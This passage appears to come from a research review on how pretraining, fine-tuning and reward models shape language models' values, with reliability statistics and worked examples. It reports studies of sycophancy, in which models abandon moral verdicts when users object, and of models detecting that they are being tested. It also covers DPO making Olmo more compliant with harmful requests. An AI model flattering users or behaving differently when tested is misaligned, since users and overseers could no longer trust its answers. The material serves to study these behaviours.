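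Mazeika and colleagues interpret this kind of discrepancy differently. They think a model may deny favouring one country's people when asked outright, even though its choices taken together imply a ranking. "No preference" could well be a stock answer that post-training teaches for delicate questions. It could also be the more accurate answer, if the forced choices amplify differences too slight to matter. Khan and colleagues' experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but it shows how much a measure of similarity depends on the scale. If two models both chose "No preference" throughout, they would agree on 100% of the answers, but the correlation between their scores would be undefined because neither model's scores would vary.

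In the NeurIPS 2025 version of *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues compared GPT-4o's and GPT-4o-mini's utilities across seven languages, different phrasings, typing errors and option labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and found high correlations throughout. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the forced-choice method on seven newer models, with choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of choices held out from the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject. That is strong evidence of consistency within one format, but it doesn't answer Khan and colleagues' objection about changes of format.

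Even within one format, some inconsistencies look systematic. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete. No single ranking allows all three choices. Such patterns remained when the researchers fixed the prompt and the order of the options. Similarly, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* that no single utility function could reproduce a model's estimates of how much a person would pay for various items. Those models were judging somebody else's preferences, so the result bears only indirectly on their own.

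Some of the dispute may come from the choice of items. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects stable differences between items. Suppose a change of wording adds error with a variance of 0.1. If the items range from a coffee mug to an asteroid strike, their true variance might be 1, and the reliability is 1 / 1.1, or about 0.91. If the items are all lives saved in different countries, the true variance might be only 0.1, and the same error lowers reliability to 0.5. This could explain why Mazeika and colleagues found stable utilities across 500 varied outcomes while Khan and colleagues found unstable answers on narrower questions. Khan and colleagues say their work doesn't show that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid. But measurement is likely to be least reliable on narrow, contested questions, where agreement most needs explaining.

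### "Base" models that have seen instruction data

Both sides of that dispute tested finished assistants. Researchers who test base models also have to ask what the developer means by "base". Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2 says the model's pretraining data included high-quality multi-task instruction data and text that earlier Qwen models helped generate. The same is true of Olmo 3 Base.

Instruction data in the pretraining mix makes a base model easier to question, because the model is more likely to answer in the requested format. But if two such models share a preference, an experimenter could wrongly attribute it to human web text. The change from base to chat model would also understate the effect of post-training, because some of that kind of training had already happened. An experimenter can accurately label the first checkpoint "after pretraining", but would need to check the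 training mix before labelling it "before instruction data".

### Estimating reliability and the noise ceiling

A researcher can estimate reliability by measuring everything twice and correlating the results. Suppose there are 100 questions, each in eight wordings and with the options in both orders. The researcher puts four wordings in one half and four in the other at random, calculates a score for every question in each half, and correlates the two lists of 100 scores. Each half contains only half of the data, so this correlation r is too low for the full questionnaire. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects it:

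R = 2r / (1 + r)

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) applied this procedure to human survey data with 1,000 random splits, so that the result didn't depend on a single split. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) used a similar procedure on language models to test whether irrelevant text in a prompt consistently changes a model's answers to the same questions. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the halves correlated at 0.60 to 0.87, depending on the model. The formula raises 0.60 to 0.75.

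The two halves should use different wordings, because repeating the same prompt can give a misleadingly good result. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.965 between repeated runs, but warns that these show only how stably the same models generate answers. A base model that always picks option 1 would be perfectly stable. Psychologists call agreement between equivalent versions of a test parallel-forms reliability, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) argues that this is critical for language models because they are so sensitive to the prompt.

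Reliability limits the correlation that one can observe between two models. If their measurements have reliabilities R₁ and R₂, and their errors are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂)

When a prediction has no noise, the limit on its correlation with the data is instead the square root of the data's reliability. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) calculated an average limit of 0.90 for its human survey data, so about a fifth of the variance between societies was sampling noise.

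Measuring the noise ceiling means comparing two training runs that differ only in seed, so it requires retraining as well as repeated questioning. Suppose the ceiling is 0.72 and each run's measurements have a reliability of 0.8. Dividing 0.72 by 0.8 gives 0.90, so the seeds caused a small real difference, and measurement error accounts for the rest of the shortfall from 1. Developers usually release only one run of a base model, so outsiders can estimate reliability but not the noise ceiling.

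### A convergence that is only better measurement

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two base models' values correlate at 0.475 and the values of the two chat models made from them correlate at 0.76. Post-training appears to have made the models much more alike. The researcher then splits the wordings in half and correlates the results from the two halves, getting 0.33 for each base model and 0.67 for each chat model. The Spearman–Brown formula converts these correlations into reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8.

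| | Observed correlation | Reliability of each model | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two base models** | 0.475 | 0.5 | 0.475 / 0.5 = 0.95 |
| **Two chat models** | 0.76 | 0.8 | 0.76 / 0.8 = 0.95 |

Both models in each pair have the same reliability, so √(R₁R₂) equals that reliability. After the correction, the base models are as similar as the chat models. Post-training did make the answers more consistent, but all of the apparent convergence came from the better measurement this allowed.

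The correction, known as the correction for attenuation, depends on several assumptions. The most doubtful is that the two models' errors are independent. A shared position bias or a biased judge violates this assumption, and the correction magnifies the resulting error. If a shared bias contributed 0.10 of the base models' 0.475, it would contribute 0.20 of the corrected 0.95. The formula also treats errors as random noise around a stable preference, and gpt-oss-20b's circular choices give reason to doubt that.

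The estimate of reliability must also be accurate. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the two-item personality scales in its human data had estimated reliabilities between 0.30 and 0.60, and that correcting with these underestimates inflated the correlations too much. In the invented example, an estimate of 0.4 for the base models would give a corrected correlation of 1.19, which is impossible. An estimate of 0.48 would give 0.99, which is also wrong but less obviously so. Studies should therefore report the uncertainty of both the raw and corrected correlations.

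The formula is for ordinary (Pearson) correlations. It is only approximate for rank correlations, as *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* notes, and it doesn't apply to percentages of matching answers. It works for the cosine similarity that Mazeika and colleagues used only if each model's utilities average zero, which makes cosine similarity equal to correlation. No formula can establish that the base and chat scores measure the same thing. Base models' scores might match because they reflect what people write on the web, and chat models' scores because they reflect what an assistant ought to say.

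Collecting more data is a better test than applying the correction alone. If the researcher writes four times as many equivalent wordings, the base models' reliability should rise from 0.5 to 0.8, according to the general Spearman–Brown formula. Their observed correlation should then rise from 0.475 to about 0.76, the same as for the chat models. If it stays near 0.475, the correction was wrong.

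## Following values through the stages of one model's training

Some developers release a checkpoint after every stage of training, so a researcher can look for the origin of a model's values without training anything. The researcher asks the base, SFT, DPO and final chat models the same questions and sees at which stage the answers change.

The wording, prompt format and scoring have to stay the same at every stage. The correlation between the base model's scores and the scores after SFT, corrected for reliability, then indicates how much of the ranking SFT preserved.

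*RoleConflictBench* (2025) gives stage-by-stage figures for OLMo 2, using scenarios in which two social roles make competing demands. In family scenarios, benevolence made up 37% of the values expressed by the base model, 64% after SFT and 83% in the final model. In occupation scenarios, security's share rose from 55% to 82% after SFT, then fell to 78% in the final model. Only benevolence kept rising after SFT, so a single model may acquire different values at different stages.

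### Olmo 3 from base model to chat model

*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) follows Olmo-3-7B-Instruct through five checkpoints: the base model, the model after SFT on reasoning examples, the model after a second round of SFT on ordinary assistant responses, the DPO model, and the final model after reinforcement learning.

They did not ask Olmo for its opinions. Their test consisted of 43,960 user requests, each of which forces a choice between two values from a list of 265. Every request came with 14 sample responses by Claude Opus 4, ranging from strongly opposing to strongly favouring each value. A judge model used these to place Olmo's response on a scale from 0 to 6 for both values, and the value with the higher position won. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each value i a score sᵢ such that

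P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

The ranking changed most in the second round of SFT and in DPO, less in the first round of SFT, and least in reinforcement learning, which rewarded Olmo only for answers that a program can verify. Safety-related values ranked low in the base model because it tended to go along with harmful requests. SFT, whose data include examples written for safety, raised values such as trauma responsiveness and age-appropriateness, but DPO lowered them again.

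Sun and colleagues concluded that most of the fall at DPO happened because the model began to refuse less. For many values on the list, the sample response that favours the value most strongly is a refusal. A model shows respect for intellectual property, for example, by declining the request. A model that refuses less therefore scores lower on all of these values at once. Sun and colleagues also rebuilt the test so that neither the requests nor the sample responses involved refusals. The values linked to refusal in the first test still tended to move together, though less strongly, so they may reflect a more general caution.

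The same problem affects comparisons between developers. On the original test, the Claude models tended to rank values higher the more closely those values were linked to refusal, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 strongly tended to rank them lower.

Sun and colleagues also tried to predict how DPO would change the model's values from its dataset alone. For each pair of responses, they subtracted the model's activations (the numbers a network computes at each layer) on the worse response from its activations on the better one, then averaged these differences over the dataset to get a vector d. They used the sample responses to find a direction uᵢ in the same space for each value. The predicted change in value i is the dot product d · uᵢ. The predicted and actual changes had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.741, but the researchers acknowledge that the method may only have detected that the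 dataset discourages refusing.

Some of their other runs show that a dataset's effect depends on the starting model. When they swapped the better and worse responses in a smaller DPO set, Olmo's values moved further than they had with the original labels. In another dataset, the preferred response was consistently the safer one in each pair, yet training on it made Olmo less safe, because even the preferred responses were less cautious than what Olmo would have written by itself. A less cautious model might have become safer on the same data. If so, one dataset could make two models more alike by moving them in opposite directions, and studying only one of the models would give a misleading picture of the dataset's effect.

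### Character traits early in pretraining

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, started much earlier in training, with 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B. They studied persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits, for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour.

A base model can't reliably follow an instruction to be evil, but it can write a villain. The researchers had each checkpoint continue a description of a character called Alex who means harm, and then a description of a harmless Alex. A judge model threw out incoherent continuations and those that did not show the intended character. The vector is the difference between the average activations on the two sets of text:

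v = h(evil) − h(harmless)

To test the vector, they added it to the activations h while the model was writing:

h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

Here μ is the typical size of the activations at that layer, and c sets the strength of the push. If the responses become more evil, the vector has captured something that affects what the model writes. In one test, steering raised the evil score by an average of 11 points, from a baseline of 1.5 out of 100.

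Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Checkpoints before that could not write well enough for the method to work, so the traits may have formed earlier. Evil reached its full effect early, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Early vectors could steer the finished chat model, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining. The results were broadly similar for Apertus-8B, whose first available checkpoint is 1.4% of the way through pretraining, except that its evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat model.

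The experiment by Moskvoretskii and colleagues doesn't fully support their conclusion that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses it. Steering shows that an internal representation of villainy survives post-training, but any model that writes convincing villains needs such a representation. Elicited values, by contrast, concern what the model does when nobody steers it.

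Their result for DPO on Olmo models and Sun and colleagues' result can both be true, although they seem to conflict. DPO made Olmo harder to steer towards evil and sycophancy, but it also lowered Olmo's safety-related values. A model can become more willing to help with a dangerous request without becoming more malicious.

Evidence on narrower behaviour suggests that SFT does more than strengthen or weaken existing tendencies. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) told models to answer as people with particular attributes, such as a high tolerance for risk, and measured how far each attribute shifted the answers. If a training stage only scaled these shifts up or down, multiplying all the earlier shifts by one number would predict the later ones. For OLMo-3's SFT stage, the best multiplier left 97% of the error that came from assuming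 no change, compared with 27% for the DPO stage.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages for how readily a model gives up a moral verdict when the user objects. Most lineages already gave way before post-training. But post-training, at least where it included SFT, mainly determined which of the 240 questions a model gave way on. For Tülu 3 8B, predicting the final pattern from the model's own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, while predicting it from a sibling with the same base model removed only 19%. A correlation between two models' values depends on patterns like these and is unaffected by each model's average. Two base models can therefore both acquire a trait in the first 1% of pretraining and still produce chat models that disagree about particular questions.

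### What a model represents and how it answers

Post-training can change a model's answer by changing how the model represents the subject or by changing how it uses the same representation. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tried to distinguish between the two using a task with correct answers, in which six base models and their chat versions judged whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Laubrock compared the models' answers with those of probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the models' activations.

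The measure was d′, which is 0 for guessing and negative for a judge that is wrong more often than right. A d′ of 1 means picking the AI text out of a human–AI pair about 76% of the time. On short chat messages, the probes had a median d′ of 1.35, or about 83% correct, while the models' own answers were mostly near or below zero. Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56), although the activations still contained the information. The effect varied, and only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type showed a decline under all three prompt wordings.

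In models whose developers had released every training stage, most of the change came at SFT. OLMo 2's d′ on textbook summaries fell from −0.12 to −0.50 at SFT and then changed little, ending at −0.44. OLMo 3 Instruct was an exception, as its judgement of chat messages got worse only at DPO.

Post-training had the opposite effect on statements containing "not", such as the claim that an Indian city is not in China. Probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model. Several base models could not do this in their answers, and post-training largely fixed the problem.

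Laubrock also copied activations from one checkpoint into another partway through a prompt. In the two models tested on authorship, copying activations from the middle layers onwards transferred the change when they came from the question after the text, but not when they came from the text itself. This supports the view that post-training mainly changed how the models used their representations. The results were less clear in earlier layers, and for negated statements the representation of the statement also contributed.

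Other measurements suggest that representations do change at SFT. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), probes recovered information about the current context from OLMo 2, and their accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at SFT and then levelled off. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared the directions that probes used to detect whether an Olmo model was being tested. The directions were nearly identical in the SFT, DPO and final reasoning models (cosines of at least 0.998), but their cosine with the base model's direction was 0.72 for the 7B model and 0.83 for the 32B model.

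None of these studies is directly about values, and it would be hard to repeat Laubrock's for views on a carbon tax because there is no correct answer to score a probe against. One could train a probe to recognize whether a sentence supports the tax, but a model that represents this distinction perfectly may favour neither side.

### Tracking the similarity of two lineages

Following one model shows when its values changed, but not whether they became more like another model's. For that, the researcher needs two lineages with released checkpoints. If aₜ and bₜ are the two models' lists of scores after stage t, their similarity and the change in it are

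Sₜ = sim(aₜ, bₜ)
ΔSₜ = Sₜ − Sₜ₋₁

The final similarity is the base models' similarity plus the ΔS of every later stage. Suppose the similarity, corrected for reliability, is 0.45 between the base models, 0.70 after SFT, 0.68 after DPO and 0.69 at the end (these numbers are invented). SFT added 0.25 and the later stages changed it very little, but 0.45 of the final 0.69 was there before post-training began.

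A rising correlation doesn't always mean that the gap between two models has narrowed. Suppose the base models' scores each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.4. Post-training then shifts both models' scores by the same amount on each item. The shifts differ between items, with a variance of 1, and are uncorrelated with the base scores. The covariance rises from 0.4 to 1.4 and each variance from 1 to 2, so the correlation rises to 0.7, but the gap between the two models on each item hasn't changed. A researcher can see this only by reporting the differences between the models' scores as well as the correlation.

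Comparing checkpoints from different stages also helps. If B's SFT model resembles A's base model more than B's base model did, B has moved towards something that A had before any post-training. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) includes such a comparison for creative writing. Stories by the SFT version of Zephyr, another open model, were 24.9% less surprising per token under OLMo 2's base model than stories by Zephyr's base model. After DPO the figure was 24.0%, so DPO added no further reduction. The drop might be a sign of convergence, or Zephyr's prose may have become plainer and easier for any model to predict.

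In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed two model lineages through corresponding stages of training, though they too measured text rather than values. They compared responses to open-ended prompts from OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which starts from Llama 3.1. Using embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning), they found that the average distance between the two models' responses fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. Over the same stages, the models diverged in their use of headers and in how they opened and closed responses. The researchers did not treat the base models as a comparable stage because those models needed prompts filled with examples.

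Part of the fall in distance could come from each model repeating itself more. If W is the average cosine similarity between a model's own responses to a prompt, the average similarity between two models' responses is

√(W_A · W_B) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between their average responses. Qiu and colleagues' distances correspond to similarities of 0.748 after SFT and 0.828 after DPO. If W had risen from 0.80 to 0.885 in both models, which is an invented figure, cos θ would have stayed at about 0.935 and the whole fall would be due to repetition. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that models from these two families already repeated themselves heavily after SFT and did so slightly more after DPO.

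The noise ceiling also changes during training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compared pretraining runs of the small Pythia models that differed only in seed. Similarity between runs rose sharply until step 256, fell sharply until about step 2,000 and then recovered slowly, with little recovery in the smallest models. A drop in similarity between two lineages at an early checkpoint may therefore have nothing to do with their data.

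### From dates to causes

Released checkpoints show when a model's values changed, but they don't isolate the cause, because each stage combines an algorithm, a set of examples and any models that wrote or rated those examples. When Olmo's safety-related values rose at SFT, the cause could have been the safety examples, the other examples, or the tendencies of the models that wrote the responses.

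Finding the cause means changing the data and training again. The interpretability company Goodfire did this for Olmo 3's DPO stage, which had made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, for instance when the user presented them as fiction (Allen Institute for AI [Ai2], 2026). Goodfire traced part of the increase to individual pairs in the public dataset whose preferred response encouraged compliance and whose rejected response discouraged it, then tested targeted changes. Laubrock found that adding about 2,000 labelled judgements to the SFT data could change the direction of a model's answers.

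A tendency that appears at one stage of training in one model lineage may appear at a different stage in another. Huang and Cai found that the tendency to abandon a verdict under pressure was already present in the first available checkpoint of K2-Horizon 3.7B, and that in Apertus 8B it rose at SFT. In OLMo-3 7B it jumped during mid-training, when instruction data entered the mix. On their scale, the extra probability of doing so rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues used the pattern of changes from one pair of checkpoints to predict the changes in another pair, adjusting only for overall strength. The borrowed pattern did worse than a single multiplier in 40 of 42 cases.

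Two lineages whose values converge at SFT may have learned from the same examples. OLMo 2's SFT data are a version of the Tülu 3 mixture, so convergence between those two lineages would be unsurprising. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also come from the same institute.

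## Training different base models on the same data

In one developer's checkpoints, the base model and the post-training data always come as a pair. Cross-tuning separates them by fine-tuning each of several base models on each of several datasets. With two base models and two datasets, this produces real versions of the models AX, AY, BX and BY from the earlier hypothetical example.

The experimenter first picks the bases and the datasets. The datasets should differ substantially in the stances they contain, since near-copies would make the data look unimportant. The experimenter then trains every base on every dataset, with the same prompt format and training settings. Each combination needs several seeds, because a difference between two bases trained on the same dataset means little if two runs of one base on that dataset differ just as much. Finally, the experimenter asks all the models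 the same questions, turns each model's answers into a list of scores, and checks whether the lists are more alike when models share a base or when they share a dataset.

### Cognitive biases in OLMo and T5

Itzhak and colleagues introduced cross-tuning in July 2025 to study cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. One example is preferring a treatment that 90% of patients survive to one that kills 10%. They used two base models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, and the two datasets that had originally turned these models into assistants. T5's dataset was Flan, which contains over 1,000 language tasks written as single instructions and answers, and OLMo's was Tulu-2, which is built around conversations.

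They chose these models because the finished versions had some opposite biases. The certainty effect, a preference for a sure outcome over a more valuable uncertain one, scored 0.17 in the original Flan-T5 and −0.13 in the original OLMo assistant. Swapping the datasets could therefore show whether a bias depended on the base model or the data.

The researchers measured 32 biases, mostly by asking each question in two versions, one neutral and one designed to trigger the bias. For anchoring, both versions ask a manager what share of the testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol, but the biased version first asks whether the share should exceed 74%. If a model answers 40% to the neutral version and 60% to the biased one, its score is (60 − 40) / 60, or about 0.33. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the model's answer shifted in the direction opposite to the expected bias.

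Training each of two base models on each of two datasets with three random seeds produced twelve models. On four graphics processors, each OLMo model took about five days to train and each T5 model about ten, so training all twelve one after another would take roughly 90 days.

One measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is, was negative for all six OLMo models (−0.06 to −0.31) and positive for all six T5 models (0.06 to 0.11), whichever dataset they were trained on. The base models did not show this pattern before this training, when OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03. A base model can therefore influence how its chat models behave without showing the same behaviour itself.

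### How strongly the models group by base

To judge all 32 biases together, Itzhak and colleagues used the silhouette score, which measures how well a set of groups fits the data. For each model, let a be its average distance from the other models in its own group and b its average distance from the models in the other group. The model's silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A value near 1 means the model is much closer to its own group than to the other group. Zero means it is equally close to both, and a negative value means it is closer to the other group. The score for the whole grouping is the average of the models' scores.

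The researchers calculated the score twice, first with one number per bias and then with one number for each of 6,000 scenarios. They also tried it on six models that other developers had made from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

| Grouping | One number per bias | One number per scenario | Llama 2 and Mistral models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By base model** | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| **By instruction dataset** | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
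| **At random** | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| **By an algorithm that sees no labels** | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |

A permutation test checks whether scores like these could arise by chance. The researchers shuffled the group labels 100 times, recalculated the score each time, and called the real score significant if it beat 95% of the shuffled ones. The score for grouping the twelve models by base was significant in both versions, but the score for grouping them by dataset was significant only when every scenario had its own number. The datasets therefore had a detectable but weaker effect.

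Both effects are small on a scale that goes up to 1. When each bias was represented by a single number, models with different bases were only about 12% further apart than models with the same base.

Itzhak and colleagues published the scores for every run, so one can also express their result as correlations. Averaging each combination's scores over its three seeds and then correlating the averages across the 32 biases gives the following:

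| | Different dataset | Same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| **Different base** | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| **Same base** | 0.41 | (needs separate seeds) |

Models that share neither a base nor a dataset have an average correlation of 0.26. Sharing a base adds 0.15 and sharing a dataset adds 0.03, so the largest part left to explain is the correlation between models that share neither. Each correlation behind these averages is computed from only 32 biases and has a standard error of about 0.15, so the exact sizes of the gains are very uncertain.

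The measurements are noisy across seeds. The three T5 models trained on Flan differ only in seed, yet their scores correlate at −0.14, −0.14 and 0.58. Scores for some biases also vary widely between seeds of OLMo trained on Tulu-2, with negativity bias at −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10. An experimenter who had trained each combination only once could easily have reached a different conclusion.

The Llama 2 and Mistral models show the same pattern, but six models are too few for a convincing test. Six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect grouping by base would have a one in ten chance of occurring at random. The paper does not report statistical significance for these scores.

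### From cognitive biases to values

The base models in the main experiment differ in size and design as well as pretraining text. T5 has 11 billion parameters and separate networks for processing the prompt and generating the answer, while OLMo has 7 billion and uses a single network for both. Any of these differences could have separated the two groups. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B are much more alike in size and design, so it is informative that the models trained from them grouped by base, despite the small sample.

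The training method may also have favoured the base. To save computation, Itzhak and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the fine-tuned version is

W′ = W + (α / r) · BA

where B and A are narrow matrices, r is their width and α sets the size of the addition. A small r limits the kinds of change that training can make. The researchers used fairly large values of r, from 64 to 512, and confirmed that their models made at least 85% of the gain on MMLU that full fine-tuning had produced. The match on biases was looser. Averaged over seeds, their models' bias scores correlated with those of the fully fine-tuned originals at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Flan-T5's status quo bias was 0.86, for example, but the LoRA versions averaged 0.19.

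The datasets could have differed more. The researchers cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, and the Tulu-2 mixture contains a sample of Flan as well as conversations from ShareGPT, the other dataset used in the Llama 2 and Mistral comparison. This overlap would make models trained on different datasets more alike and so make the data's influence look smaller than it is.

The most serious limitation of this evidence for studying value similarity is that cognitive biases are not values. Instruction data seldom teach a model anchoring bias, so swapping the data unsurprisingly had little effect. But the same data may well contain opinions, and there is good evidence that fine-tuning on opinions can determine a model's stances. When Huang and Cai tested moral verdicts under pressure, the base model was an even worse predictor of the final pattern than a sibling with different post-training.

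Post-training can also strengthen a tendency that is barely present in the base model. According to *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), base models almost never changed their answers to follow a misleading cue, such as an answer suggested by the user. Their activations contained a faint version of the direction linked to these biases, and alignment tuning made it three to five times stronger and reoriented it.

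### Reward models and the greatest thing ever

Reward models provide more direct evidence about values. A reward model scores how good a response to a prompt is. Developers train it on pairs of better and worse responses, then use it to score a chat model's answers during reinforcement learning. They usually build it from an existing language model, so it may inherit preferences from that model as well as learn them from the pairs.

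Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for such preferences by having each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens to score, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000. One developer had released reward models on both bases. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to forms of "love", and the Llama version preferred "freedom".

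The study compared the token rankings of ten reward models across all 45 pairs. According to the team's later paper, whether two models shared a base accounted for 27% of the variance in how similar their rankings were. This estimate alone is weak evidence about causes, since the reward models also differed in developer, size and training data. When the researchers added developer, size and position on the RewardBench leaderboard to the regression, leaderboard position became the main predictor. In the best-fitting version, its coefficient was 0.69, compared with 0.05 for the base.

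However, leaderboard position is a poor control because you can nearly infer a model's base from it. The three large Gemma models ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th, the six Llama models ranked between 10th and 20th, and a small Gemma model ranked 31st. A regression on these ten models can't reliably separate the effect of a model's base from that of its size or quality.

In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) replaced single examples with 263 words that psychologists had already classified as associated with agency (such as "freedom", "success" and "ability") or communion (such as "love", "family" and "friendship"). They used 54 wordings of a question about the best or the worst thing in the world. For the best thing, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and communion words lower.

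The differences had a Cohen's d (the gap between two averages, in standard deviations) of 0.40 to 0.43. If the ranks followed bell curves, a d of 0.4 would mean that a random draw from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The groups overlap heavily, but the effect is not negligible.

The pattern reversed for the worst thing, with Llama models ranking communion words higher. A reward model might score "freedom" highly as an answer to anything simply because the word is common, but that wouldn't explain why its ranking changes with the question. Some of the other differences that Christian and colleagues found fail this check. Llama models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma models did for both the best and the worst thing, which looks more like a general tendency to score those words highly than a view about authority. The difference for words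 about care did reverse, with Gemma models ranking them higher for the best thing and Llama models ranking them higher for the worst.

### The same preference data on both bases

Those ten reward models came from several developers, so the difference might still have come from how they were trained. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B IT, with the same preference pairs and settings for both. They used either about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset or between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback.

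In the Skywork run, the gap between the two reward models narrowed over the first 4,000 training steps and then stayed roughly constant until the end, at step 9,578. The models moved towards each other, as the Gemma-based one came to score agency words such as "choice" more highly and the Llama-based one did the same for communion words such as "families". The source of the preference data made little difference, but removing most of the gap seemed to take about 100,000 pairs.

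There were two exceptions. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and it still differed from the other two after training on 106,000 pairs. Llama and Gemma reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs also still differed strikingly. That team used a method designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its preferences. The number of pairs needed to remove a difference therefore depends on the two base models and the training method, and 100,000 isn't always enough.

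These experiments are weak as measurements because Christian and colleagues used LoRA and tracked the gap with a single question. They also fixed the seed and reported no repeated runs, so readers can't tell how large the gap would be between two Llama reward models that differ only in seed.

### How much of the difference comes from pretraining

Both starting models had already been post-trained as assistants, so a preference that the paper attributes to the "base model" could come from Meta's or Google's post-training. For example, Llama could have acquired a preference for "freedom" from its preference data, and the later training, which was identical for both models, would then have left part of it in place.

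Christian and colleagues partly answer this by looking at the pretrained versions. They ranked 82 nouns from the two lists by the probability each model gave them as the next token. The pretrained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B differed in the same way as the chat models. Llama ranked agency words higher for the best thing and communion words higher for the worst thing. The statistical interaction was highly significant in both comparisons (F = 43.2 for the pretrained models and 58.3 for the chat models).

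The difference therefore existed before Meta's and Google's post-training, at least in these two small models. But this doesn't show how much of the gap between the reward models came from pretraining, because post-training could have enlarged the difference or replaced it with a similar one.

An example from another model family shows why matching answers don't prove inheritance. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), researchers asked Olmo-3-7B to choose a random popular butterfly. The base model and the SFT model both favoured the monarch, but the SFT data also contained a request for a random popular butterfly that could explain the SFT model's answer. Overall, the SFT model's deeper biases were more likely than its shallower ones to match the base model's answers. Asked for a random number, the SFT model favoured 42, which is the reply in one of its training examples.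 Outsiders can't search for such examples in the post-training data for Llama and Gemma because Meta and Google have not released it.

The pretrained Qwen2.5 would be even less reliable evidence, because Alibaba used Qwen2 chat models to filter its pretraining data and to write part of it, as *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* notes. A preference for communion in the pretrained model might have come from those chat models.

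Christian and colleagues also compared larger chat models, using a score for each possible answer:

score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the probability that a Gemma model gives the answer and q is the probability that a Llama model gives it. The first factor keeps answers that neither model would give from dominating. To test the score, the researchers fine-tuned a Gemma model to give ten words about authority as its answers, and the score ranked all ten at the top. When they compared seven Llama models with three Gemma models, "freedom" scored higher than "love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with model size.

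This growth seems to conflict with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that more capable models have more similar utilities. But the score might grow only because larger models give their most common answers more consistently. If Llama answers "freedom" 60% of the time and Gemma 10%, the score is 0.63. If the percentages become 90% and 5%, the score rises to 1.37, even if each model's most common answer stays the same. Mazeika and colleagues also compared rankings of 500 outcomes, and two models could agree on most of those while giving different answers to one question about the greatest thing.

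### Honesty and kindness during preference training

In another experiment, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied the base model, the data and the algorithm together. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (presented at ICLR 2026) studied how models balance honesty against kindness. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake, and a speaker who thinks it deserves one star out of five has to say how it tasted. The model picks from eight phrases, such as "amazing" and "not amazing".

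Psychologists had already developed a statistical model for this situation. It treats the speaker as choosing a phrase u with a probability that rises with its total utility:

P(u) ∝ exp( α [ ω_inf U_inf(u) + ω_soc U_soc(u) + ω_pre U_pre(u) ] )

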